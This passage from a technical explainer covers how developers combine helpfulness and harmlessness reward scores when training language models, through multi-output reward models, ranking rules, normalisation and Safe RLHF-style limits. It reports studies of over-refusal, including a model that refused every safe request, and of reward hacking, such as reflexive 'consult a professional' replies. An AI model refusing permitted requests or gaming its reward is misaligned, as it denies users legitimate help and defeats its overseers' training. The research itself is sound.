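But the negative correlation depends on looking only at the top ten. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, the correlation is about +0.67, so models that score higher on helpfulness usually score higher on harmlessness too. Choosing models by their overall score can create a negative correlation by itself, because a model with a mediocre helpfulness score gets into the top ten only if its harmlessness score is high, and vice versa.

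The benchmark also includes general chat models such as GPT-4o, which ranked first on harmlessness and sixth on helpfulness. The 19 models differ in size, training data and method, so their rankings cannot isolate the effect of training on both goals. Eurus, for instance, was built for difficult reasoning problems, which could explain its lead on helpfulness even if the two goals don't conflict.

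### One network with several outputs

A developer can also train one network with separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. The network processes a response once and turns it into a list of numbers, and each output calculates a score from that list. This takes about half as much computation as running two networks of the same size.

Separate outputs remove one source of conflict, because a refusal can score low on helpfulness and high on harmlessness instead of getting a single number. However, training each output still changes the shared layers, which could contain competing neurons like the ones Tanwar and Atanasova found. Their reward models had only one output each, so their results do not show whether a second output would reduce the competition.

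A well-known early example is ArmoRM (2024), which scores several attributes of a response and uses a small additional network to set the weight of each. It needed more than 585,000 examples for the attribute scores and about a million for the weights. On the RMB benchmark it ranked seventh of 19 on helpfulness and fourteenth on harmlessness, so having several outputs did not make it equally good at both.

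Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, wanted to get good attribute scores from less data. Their shared network has one output for overall preference, trained on ordinary comparisons, and others for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, trained on numerical ratings. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

loss = −log σ(w·f(winner) − w·f(loser)) + ‖V·f(response) − ratings‖²

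f is the list of numbers from the shared network, and w and V are the weights that turn it into an overall score and a set of attribute scores. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The two terms can use different responses, so the developer does not need both kinds of label for the same data.

Training on comparisons and attribute ratings together improved both kinds of output. With Gemma 2B as the starting model and 40,000 comparisons, adding the attribute ratings raised the overall-preference output's average on RewardBench from 64.2 to 71.0. Its score on the safety portion rose from 66.2 to 81.1, even though none of the attributes was harmlessness. The attribute outputs' average rose from 55.8 to 65.4.

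Zhang and colleagues also trained the two parts as separate networks and averaged their scores. When they used this pair to pick the best of many responses, it did worse than the overall-preference network alone, because the attribute network was weak and made the average less reliable. The shared network did better than both. Splitting a reward model in two can therefore make it worse if one half has too little good data.

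Some of the improvement may have come from the ratings themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models trained on numerical ratings did much better than models trained on pairwise preferences for the same responses.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, given enough data, joint training reduces the error of both parts. But the proof assumes that responses with higher overall scores also tend to have higher attribute ratings. That assumption is reasonable for correctness and coherence, but much less so for helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's data, where a model trained on one did worse than chance on the other.

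*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on helpfulness and harmlessness, for a model that answers questions about images. GPT-4o rated each response from −2 to 2 on both qualities and assigned each quality a weight for that question. The researchers then trained three kinds of reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter network. The first had a single output for the weighted total. For the second, they trained outputs for the two separate scores, froze them, and trained a small network to combine them. The third learned the separate scores and the weighted total together.

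| Reward model | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy | Accuracy on the weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | – | – | 79.1% |
| Separate scores first, then combined | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| All learned together | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

These figures are for pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2 points. Learning to predict the weighted total alongside the separate scores made both separate scores more accurate, so here the training signals helped each other. Learning in stages did worse on the total, which Wen and colleagues attribute to first-stage errors carrying over into the second.

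The best model's 17-point lead over the single-output model is harder to interpret. The single-output model was trained only on the final totals, while the best model was also trained on the two ratings behind each total, so it had more information as well as more outputs. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. The experiment also didn't include a version with two separate networks, so it cannot show whether sharing a network hurts performance.

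The two-output design has therefore not been shown to avoid the interference that Tanwar and Atanasova found. Testing this would require training single-output, two-output and two-network models on the same conflicting labels. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a two-output Bradley-Terry model for Anthropic's data that would be a natural starting point.

This design also has a problem with Anthropic's data, where each pair is labeled for only one quality. Each output would learn only from its own kind of conversation and could be badly wrong on the other's prompts, as Anthropic's one-sided models were. Two separate networks would have the same problem. Meta reduced it by training each of its models on some of the other's data. A developer can avoid it by having judges label every pair on both qualities, as Dai and colleagues did.

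## How are two scores turned into one ranking?

After each response is scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, a developer still has to rank the responses, and different ways of combining the same scores can produce different winners. The developers of Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 and LLM-jp-4 mostly avoided combining the scores by using only one of the two for each prompt. Developers who add the scores together need to put them on comparable scales first, or the scores that are more spread out will determine most of the rankings.

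### Six rules and four responses

Suppose a user asks which household chemicals produce a toxic gas when mixed, and a model gives four responses. Response A gives full operational detail, including quantities. B is a safe general answer about which products to keep apart and why. C is a curt refusal. D also refuses, but suggests a poison-control line and a guide to safe cleaning. The judges return these invented scores, where h is helpfulness, s is harmlessness and 1 is the best possible score:

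| Response | h | s |
|---|---|---|
| A, full operational detail | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B, safe general answer | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C, curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D, refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Six simple rules can turn these scores into a ranking:

- Weighted sum: (1 − w) × h + w × s, where w is the weight on harmlessness
- Product: h × s
- Minimum: the lower of h and s
- Threshold: discard every response with s below a cut-off t, then rank the rest by h
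- Lexicographic order: rank by s, and use h only to break ties
- Routing: rank by h on some prompts and by s on others

| Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | B (0.80), D (0.70), A (0.60), C (0.55) |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.8 | D (0.88), B (0.86), C (0.82), A (0.42) |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.2 | A (0.78), B (0.74), D (0.52), C (0.28) |
| Product | B (0.63), D (0.40), A (0.27), C (0.10) |
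| Minimum | B (0.7), D (0.4), A (0.3), C (0.1) |
| Threshold, t = 0.5 | B, D, C (A discarded) |
| Lexicographic order | D, C, B, A |
| Routing to the helpfulness judge | A, B, D, C |
| Routing to the harmlessness judge | C and D tied, B, A |

A weighted sum trades the two qualities at a fixed rate. With equal weights, an extra 0.1 of helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.1 in harmlessness, even when the response is already dangerous. B ranks first for any weight w between 0.25 and 0.75, so a developer can be somewhat wrong about the right weight and still rank B first. A developer can fix w in advance or, as Dai and colleagues did, let it change during training.

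Some reasonable compromises cannot win under a weighted sum. Suppose a fifth response scores 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.93 for harmlessness. It is safer than B and more helpful than D, but it beats B only if w is above 0.83 and beats D only if w is below 0.68, so no weight ranks it first. It would win under a harmlessness threshold of 0.92.

The product and the minimum both penalize responses that do well on one quality but badly on the other. Under the product, a response that scores zero on either quality scores zero overall. Helpfulness therefore can't make up for serious harm, but a refusal with no helpfulness gets the same score as complete instructions for making a poison.

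With a threshold, the result depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.95 excludes B and makes D the winner, while lowering it to 0.25 readmits A, which then wins. Above the cut-off, extra safety has no effect on the ranking.

Lexicographic order puts both refusals above B, however helpful B is, because 1.0 is higher than 0.9. But the result depends on how finely the judge scores. If the judge rounds harmlessness to the nearest whole number, B, C and D all get 1 and B wins on helpfulness. A lexicographic rule therefore behaves like a threshold if the judge only scores responses as safe or unsafe, but if the judge scores to two decimal places, helpfulness will hardly ever affect the ranking.

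The ranking rule also changes what the model learns from a preference pair. Many pipelines use the best response as the winner and the worst as the loser. With equal weights, B is paired with C, so the model learns to give a useful answer rather than a curt refusal. With a weight of 0.8 or a lexicographic rule, D is paired with A, so the model learns to refuse rather than give operational detail.

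### Sending each prompt to one judge

Meta's two reward models for Llama 2 each gave a score between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, used this rule to choose between them:

reward = s, if the prompt has a safety tag or s is below 0.15

reward = h, otherwise

The researchers tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. If the question about toxic gas had a tag, C and D would tie for first. Without a tag, A would win, because its harmlessness score of 0.3 is above the cut-off, so only its helpfulness would count.

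The cut-off is a backup for catching dangerous responses to untagged prompts, and it misses many of them. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses with safety scores below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. The other 45% would have received their helpfulness scores as rewards if their prompts had no tag.

The rule can also rank an unsafe response above a refusal. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a harmlessness score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a curt but perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets 0.10. This happens because the rule compares one response's harmlessness with another's helpfulness, as if 0.14 meant the same thing on both scales.

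Touvron and colleagues then passed the chosen score through the logit function, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out scores near 0 and 1. They also whitened the results, shifting and rescaling them to a standard average and spread. Both steps came after the choice between models, so they did not change which response ranked higher. They used these steps to make training more stable and to balance the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

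DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a simpler form of routing for the general prompts in its reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each prompt belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and only the corresponding reward model scores its responses. The method has no cut-off to catch a dangerous answer to a prompt in the helpfulness set.

DeepSeek could therefore train its two judges differently. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model scored each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. The safety model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model evaluates only the final answer, while the safety model also evaluates the reasoning before it, which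 might contain harmful content.

DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. It found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where the model gets higher scores by exploiting flaws in a reward model instead of giving better responses. Routing prevents one score from offsetting the other, but the model can still exploit flaws in either reward model.

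A Japanese project applied routing to preference pairs for DPO. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, sampled four responses to each prompt and had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b score them. Most prompts went to a helpfulness judge with a scale from 1 to 10. Prompts from one safety dataset went to a harmlessness judge with a scale from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, provided the scores passed two tests:

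| Judge | Winner's minimum score | Minimum gap between winner and loser |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 1 to 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Harmlessness, 1 to 5 | 4 | 1 |

The minimum score keeps the better of two bad responses from becoming a winner. The minimum gap removes pairs that the judge scored almost equally. The researchers also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to write longer or shorter responses.

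The harmlessness score also depends on usefulness. The judge's instructions reserve scores of 1 and 2 for safety violations and assign a 3 to a response that is "safe but not useful". A curt refusal like C would probably get a 3, so it could not be a winner, but it could lose to a more useful safe response that scores 4. This keeps the safety data from just rewarding refusals. It also brings some joint scoring back into the judge's prompt, because the gap between 3 and 4 reflects usefulness instead of harm.

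Only 1,193 (about 0.8%) of the 154,561 pairs for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model came from the harmlessness judge. The finished model scored 3.69 out of 5 on a Japanese safety test, slightly higher than gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored 3.55. The project did not train a version with a different rule for combining the two scores, so this result can't show how much the rule contributed.

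Routing works well when prompts are clearly either ordinary or dangerous, but badly on prompts like the one about toxic gas, where both helpfulness and harmlessness matter. Neither judge ranks B first, so a pure routing rule never selects it, even though many developers would want that response.

### Why raw scores cannot simply be added

Suppose the harmlessness judge in the example scores out of 10 instead of 1, and the developer adds the two scores without noticing the difference in scale. A gets 0.9 + 3 = 3.9, B gets 9.7, C gets 10.1 and D gets 10.4. Both refusals now beat B, although only the scale of the harmlessness scores has changed. The effect is the same as giving harmlessness a weight of about 0.91.

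Reward models can differ in ways that are harder to notice than a tenfold difference in scale. If annotators agree more about helpfulness than about harm, the helpfulness model will tend to learn larger score gaps between preferred and rejected responses. Adding the two scores will then give helpfulness more influence just because its labels were more consistent.

The other rules depend on scale in different ways. Multiplying every harmlessness score by ten doesn't affect a ranking by product, but adding one to every harmlessness score can. A's product becomes 1.17 and D's 0.80, so A overtakes D. Ranking by the minimum makes sense only if a score such as 0.7 means about the same on both scales. A threshold requires a meaningful cut-off for harmlessness, but the two scales needn't be comparable. Lexicographic order needs only the order of the scores and a definition of a tie.

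Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a way to make Bradley-Terry scores suitable for adding. The developer first picks a reference response for each quality that counts as good enough. Each score r then becomes:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the reference response's score, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. This makes σ(r − r_ref) the probability that the response would be preferred to the reference, and u is the logarithm of that probability. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, and subtracting the reference score gives them one.

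The developer adds the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so the total ranks responses by this product:

P(good enough on helpfulness) × P(good enough on harmlessness)

If the two judgements are independent for a given response, this is the probability that the response is good enough on both. The halo effect matters here too, because the judgements aren't independent if a judge's view of harm influences its view of helpfulness.

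Wang and colleagues compare two responses to show the difference. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality. The other has a 45% chance on the first quality and 99% on the second. The raw scores add up to 4.4 for both, because the second response's very high score makes up for its poor one. Multiplying each response's two probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response ranks higher on the transformed scores.

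The transform also limits the reward for improving a response that is already good. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% adds about 2.3 points to a raw score. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1, training on the raw score multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by about 10. Training on the transformed score multiplies it by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably detect such a small improvement, and if it can't, training hard on the difference mostly amplifies noise.

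The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's data, with one small reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. For comparison, they used a weighted sum of the raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, according to a larger reward model that they had not used in training. The transformed sum did better than the weighted sum at every level of drift from the starting model. It also did better when the researchers skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 responses.

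The gain from picking among existing responses is the clearest evidence for the combination rule itself, because picking involves no further training and so leaves little opportunity for reward hacking. Among the trained models, the transformed sum's lead was largest for those that had drifted furthest from the starting model, but much of that lead came from less reward hacking. For example, models trained for harmlessness on raw scores often told users to consult a professional regardless of the question, and the transform made this less common.

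The larger reward model learned from the same comparisons as the small ones, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. With the transform, the developer still has to decide how much each quality counts, but does so by choosing reference responses instead of a weight. A higher reference for helpfulness delays the point where the reward levels off, so training keeps pushing for helpfulness for longer. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues raised this reference from the median to the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses, after finding that the best weighted sum slightly favoured helpfulness.

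Both parts of the transform seem necessary. In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference made no difference by itself, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse.

### Fitting one score to the other

OpenAI developed a different solution, in which a developer fits the safety score to an existing helpfulness model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, using data without any unsafe requests. They then added a second score based on written rules:

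total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature of the response, usually the probability that a simple statement about it is true, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model grader estimates these probabilities. Mu and colleagues found that models were more accurate on narrow questions like these than when rating a response against an entire policy. But the grader had to be large. Average accuracy on the statements was 94% for the largest model they tried and 44% for the smallest.

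The rules depend on the request. The ideal response to a request for criminal advice is a short apology and a refusal. If a user in distress asks about self-harm, the ideal response is a refusal that acknowledges the user's feelings. Safe requests should be answered, and the rules penalise refusing them. The rule score therefore measures how well a response follows OpenAI's policy, which covers more than harmlessness.

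The researchers fitted the weights in four steps:

1. They collected about 6,700 prompts, some unsafe and some safe.
2. For each prompt, they had a model write four responses of known quality. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content.
3. The grader calculated the features of each response, and the helpfulness model gave its usual score.
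4. They adjusted the weights to minimise a hinge loss, averaged over every pair with a better and a worse response:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a detailed recipe for a poison and 0.5 to an ideal refusal. Without the rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the rule score has to favour the refusal by 2.5 points to bring the loss to zero. If the helpfulness scores were twice as far apart, the fitted weights would have to be larger, so the procedure sets the scale of the rule score automatically. Fitting takes only minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights, and about 300 prompts for each type of response are enough.

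Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on helpfulness alone and with adding human safety comparisons to the reward model's data. Members of the research team judged the results without knowing which model had written each response:

| Training | Free of forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
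| With the rule score | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is high only when both are high. Training with the rule score gives a clearly higher F1 than training with the human comparisons, mainly because the model refuses far fewer safe requests. The lead over helpfulness-only training is only 1.3 points, and each figure has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8. The benefit is clearer on unsafe requests from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 85.7% of responses as safe for the helpfulness-only model, 95.2% for the model trained with the rule score and 98.8% for the model trained with the human comparisons.

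The first model trained with the human comparisons refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts had examples of a refusal losing to a better response, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as real answers. The researchers fixed this by adding more examples of this kind, and the table shows the results after the fix. The rule score directly penalizes refusals of safe requests, whatever the mix of examples in the reward model's data.

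In one test of the combination rule, the researchers set the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content. They also tried values ten times as large. On a smaller model, F1 was 93.1 and 92.9 with these weights, and 94.1 with fitted weights. The hand-set weights tended to make the model safer but more likely to refuse safe requests. The differences are only slightly larger than the margin of error, so fitting seems helpful but not essential.

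In the second, they used only the rule score on the safety-related prompts and kept the helpfulness score on the others. This routing rule slightly increased refusals of safe requests, which is limited evidence, from one model, that adding the scores works better than choosing between them. The rule score can also correct an overcautious reward model. Adding it to the reward model trained with human safety comparisons reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points.

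### Normalising the total can hide one score

Many developers now train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A developer with two judges can add their scores and then normalise the total, or normalise each score within the group and then add. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into computer programs, points out that when the scores are added first, the one that varies more can dominate even if the other has a substantial weight.

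The four responses show how much the order matters. The harmlessness judge again scores out of 10:

| Response | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.49 | −0.41 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.51 | −0.62 |
| D | 0.61 | 0.24 |

Adding the two scores before normalising them makes training encourage the curt refusal more than the safe general answer. Normalising each score first removes the tenfold difference in scale, so response B has the highest advantage and training discourages the curt refusal.

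In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that adding scores before normalising them loses information even when the scales match. For example, two judges might each score two responses 0 or 1. If the first response gets 0 from both judges and the second gets 1 from only one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second gets 1 from both, the totals are 0 and 2. Normalising the totals gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so the model gets no extra credit for satisfying both judges. Normalising each judge's scores before adding them gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

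GDPO normalises each score separately before adding them, then rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that adding more judges does not make the updates larger. In a test on calling software tools, with one score for correctness and another for format, it raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. A version that instead simply left out the division by the standard deviation never learned the format.

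GDPO does not resolve every conflict between judges. Suppose two responses are helpful but harmful, and a third is harmless but unhelpful, with each judge giving 0 or 1. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no training signal for the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues say that separate normalisation preserves the differences in this pattern, but they still cancel when the weights are equal. The helpfulness advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, the harmlessness advantages are the opposite, and each sum is zero. The developer has to give one quality more weight to get a signal from such a group.

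Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested a rule that makes one score conditional on another. They were training models to solve maths problems in short answers, and the models quickly learned to give shorter but less accurate answers. Halving the weight on brevity barely changed this. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. With GDPO, one model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the length limit also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

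A similar rule for safety would count helpfulness only if harmlessness is at least 0.5. Adding the scores would then give B 1.6, D 1.4, C 1.1 and A 0.3. But the maths result may not carry over to safety, which none of the GDPO experiments involved. In maths, correctness was the harder goal, and the condition stopped the model from optimising only the easier one. A model can satisfy a condition on harmlessness just by refusing, so it would still need the helpfulness score to learn to do more than refuse.

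Normalising each score can also exaggerate differences that don't matter. Suppose four lentil soup recipes get harmlessness scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. After normalising, the best and worst are 2.4 points apart, which is more than the 2.1 points between A and the two refusals in the toxic gas example, where the difference in harm was real. With equal weights, noise in the harmlessness score could then determine which recipe the model learns to prefer.

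### When every response gets the same label

A judge that only labels responses safe or unsafe avoids this problem with the soup recipes, since it would label all four safe. But if every response in a group gets the same label, the judge contributes nothing to training on that prompt. Each score equals the group average, so the harmlessness advantage is zero for every response. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) If the developer adds the scores first, the harmlessness score raises every total by the same amount, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the average. In DPO, equal labels give no winner on harmlessness, so only the helpfulness score can separate the responses.

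Giving every response the same harmlessness score does little damage when all the responses really are safe. It is worse when they are all unsafe, because the least dangerous response gets no credit and the score doesn't train the model to be safer. If the developer also adds a helpfulness score, that score alone will decide the ranking, and it may favour the response with the most useful instructions for causing harm.

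Larger groups are more likely to contain both safe and unsafe labels. If each response has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, about 19% of groups of four will contain both, compared with 56% of groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used. As the model becomes safer, mixed groups become rarer and the harmlessness judge affects fewer updates. A graded score can still separate responses when a binary label cannot, as long as the differences between grades reflect real differences in harm.

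## How is the weight between the two scores set?

A developer can pick a fixed weight for harmlessness, or set a limit on harm and let training adjust the weight until the model meets the limit. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) uses a limit, and it did better than seven fixed weights in the paper's tests. Its main weakness is that the limit applies to average harm, so very safe responses can offset dangerous ones. Later methods tighten the limit, build an order of priority into the training labels, or let the developer change the balance after training. With every method, someone has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

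### A harmlessness score with a zero point

Safe RLHF measures harmlessness with a cost model, a reward model whose score rises as a response becomes more harmful. Dai and colleagues trained it on their annotators' harmlessness rankings and safety marks. For each pair, training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

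C is a response's cost. The signs s₁ and s₂ are +1 if annotators marked the response unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it. For example, an unsafe response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss through its sign term, but one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13.

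The sign terms are also Bradley-Terry comparisons. Each compares a response with an imaginary one that has a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Nobody has to write the imaginary response, because the formula uses only its cost.

The zero point does not appear without these terms. When the researchers trained a model on the first round's harmlessness comparisons alone, it ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but got only 55.4% of the safety labels right. Adding the safety labels, as the cost model does, raised these figures to 74.5% and 95.6%. When the researchers instead used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, the language model ended up much less harmless than with Safe RLHF. A classifier learns only which side of the boundary a response falls on, so it may be poor at telling a bad response from a worse one.

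### A limit in place of a weight

Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful model whose every response had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead:

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0

J_R is the average helpfulness score, and J_C is the average cost plus a margin, d, that the developer chooses. The average cost can be at most zero when d = 0 and at most −3 when d = 3.

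The Lagrangian method turns this limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−J_R + λ × J_C]

θ stands for the language model's parameters. Training alternates between two steps. It adjusts θ to increase helpfulness minus λ times the cost, then adjusts λ according to whether the model is within the limit:

new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × J_C)

The constant α controls how fast λ changes. Suppose λ is 1 and α is 0.04. If the average cost is two points over the limit, λ rises to 1.08, and if it is two points under, λ falls to 0.92. The researchers used a moving average of the cost, so one unusual batch of responses has little effect.

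Safe RLHF divides its objective by 1 + λ, which gives harmlessness λ / (1 + λ) of the total weight. When λ is 1, the two scores have equal weight, and when λ is 4, harmlessness has 80% of the weight. The objective is therefore a weighted sum of the two scores, and the weights change as λ changes during training.

The developer chooses the limit, the starting value of λ and α. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two. A limit of 0 is fairly easy to interpret because zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe, but the strictness of −3 depends on how widely the cost model spreads its scores. If every cost doubled, a language model with an average cost of −2 would meet the −3 limit without having become any safer.

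### Seven fixed weights

To test whether adjusting λ helped, Dai and colleagues trained other models with a fixed weight, ν:

reward = helpfulness score − ν × cost

"Safe RLHF" tested weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and measured how often each model beat the starting model on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the gains were still smaller than those from the Safe RLHF method.

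A changing weight may help because a large penalty is useful early in training, when the model writes many harmful responses. Once harmfulness is within the limit, λ falls and training can focus on helpfulness instead of making safe responses even safer.

The researchers tested no fixed weight between 2 and 5. If λ settles at some value, a fixed weight of the same size rewards the same trade-off, so a finer search might have found one that works as well as Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF would still save the developer that search, although finding a good limit may also take several attempts.

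### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model with 7 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and human labels, retrained the reward and cost models, and used both models to train the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still drew harmful responses (red teaming) and added those prompts to the data.

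On the evaluation prompts, annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model. The model's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses in human comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

This improvement came from the whole procedure, including the new labels and the red teaming, so it does not show how much the adjustable weight contributed. The seven-weight test is better evidence of the weight's effect. Both results come from a small model that initially gave harmful responses about half the time, and current assistants start out much safer.

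### Can safe responses make up for dangerous ones?

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a limit on average cost permits "safety compensation". Suppose a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, which is within a limit of 0, even though the second response is unsafe.

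One test used a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the limit on average cost did not make the model safer, as expected from the formula, in which λ falls whenever the average is within the limit.

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). Safe responses then count as zero instead of offsetting unsafe ones, so the average in the example becomes 2.5 and the penalty applies. On safe responses, the model is trained only for helpfulness. λ never falls, and it rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response, up to a maximum set by the developer.

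| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

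The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear example of compensation. The cost model gave its responses an average cost almost seven points below zero, yet rated about 23% of them unsafe. RePO produced more safe responses from both starting models and slightly raised their average helpfulness scores, which Safe RLHF lowered.

Both methods trained against the cost model that produced the first two columns of results, so the GPT-4 ratings are a better check. These also favour RePO, though they are much lower, perhaps partly because they come from a different mix of prompts.

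In Safe RLHF, a developer can reduce compensation by choosing a lower limit. This leaves less room for unsafe responses, though a few responses with extremely low costs can still offset them. RePO prevents this but depends more on the cost model scoring each response correctly. If the cost model keeps rating some harmless answers as unsafe, λ will rise to its maximum and training will discourage those answers.

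*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the limit on the average cost. It argues that a limit on every response would make training focus on the worst possible one, which would be brittle. Its penalty has a fixed weight and applies to max(average cost − limit, 0), so it has no effect until the average exceeds the limit. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the penalty is zero. The brittleness argument is weaker against RePO, which averages the violations instead of concentrating on the largest one.

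### Limits with a margin for error

A model can also seem to meet the limit because the developer happened to test it on easy prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. The developer chooses a limit on average cost and an acceptable chance of releasing a model that breaks it. Training aims for a stricter limit than the real one, to leave a margin. The finished model then has to pass a test on prompts that the researchers kept out of training:

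upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √n)

Here n is the number of test responses, and t is a number from a standard statistical table that grows as the developer requires more confidence. If the upper bound is above the limit, the method returns no model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the acceptable chance of failure is 10%, and the test responses have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 responses, the upper bound on the average cost is −0.10, so the model passes. With 100 responses, the upper bound is 0.45, so it fails because the test was too small to rule out an average above zero.

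In 30 trials with a failure allowance of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. The researchers also compared it with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF met only the first three, but they ran only one trial at each limit.

The guarantee still covers only average cost, so low costs on some responses can offset high costs on others. It also holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues note that attackers may change their wording to get around the training.

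A more basic problem is that they left out the sign terms when training their cost model. A statistical guarantee that average cost is below zero is much less useful if zero does not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

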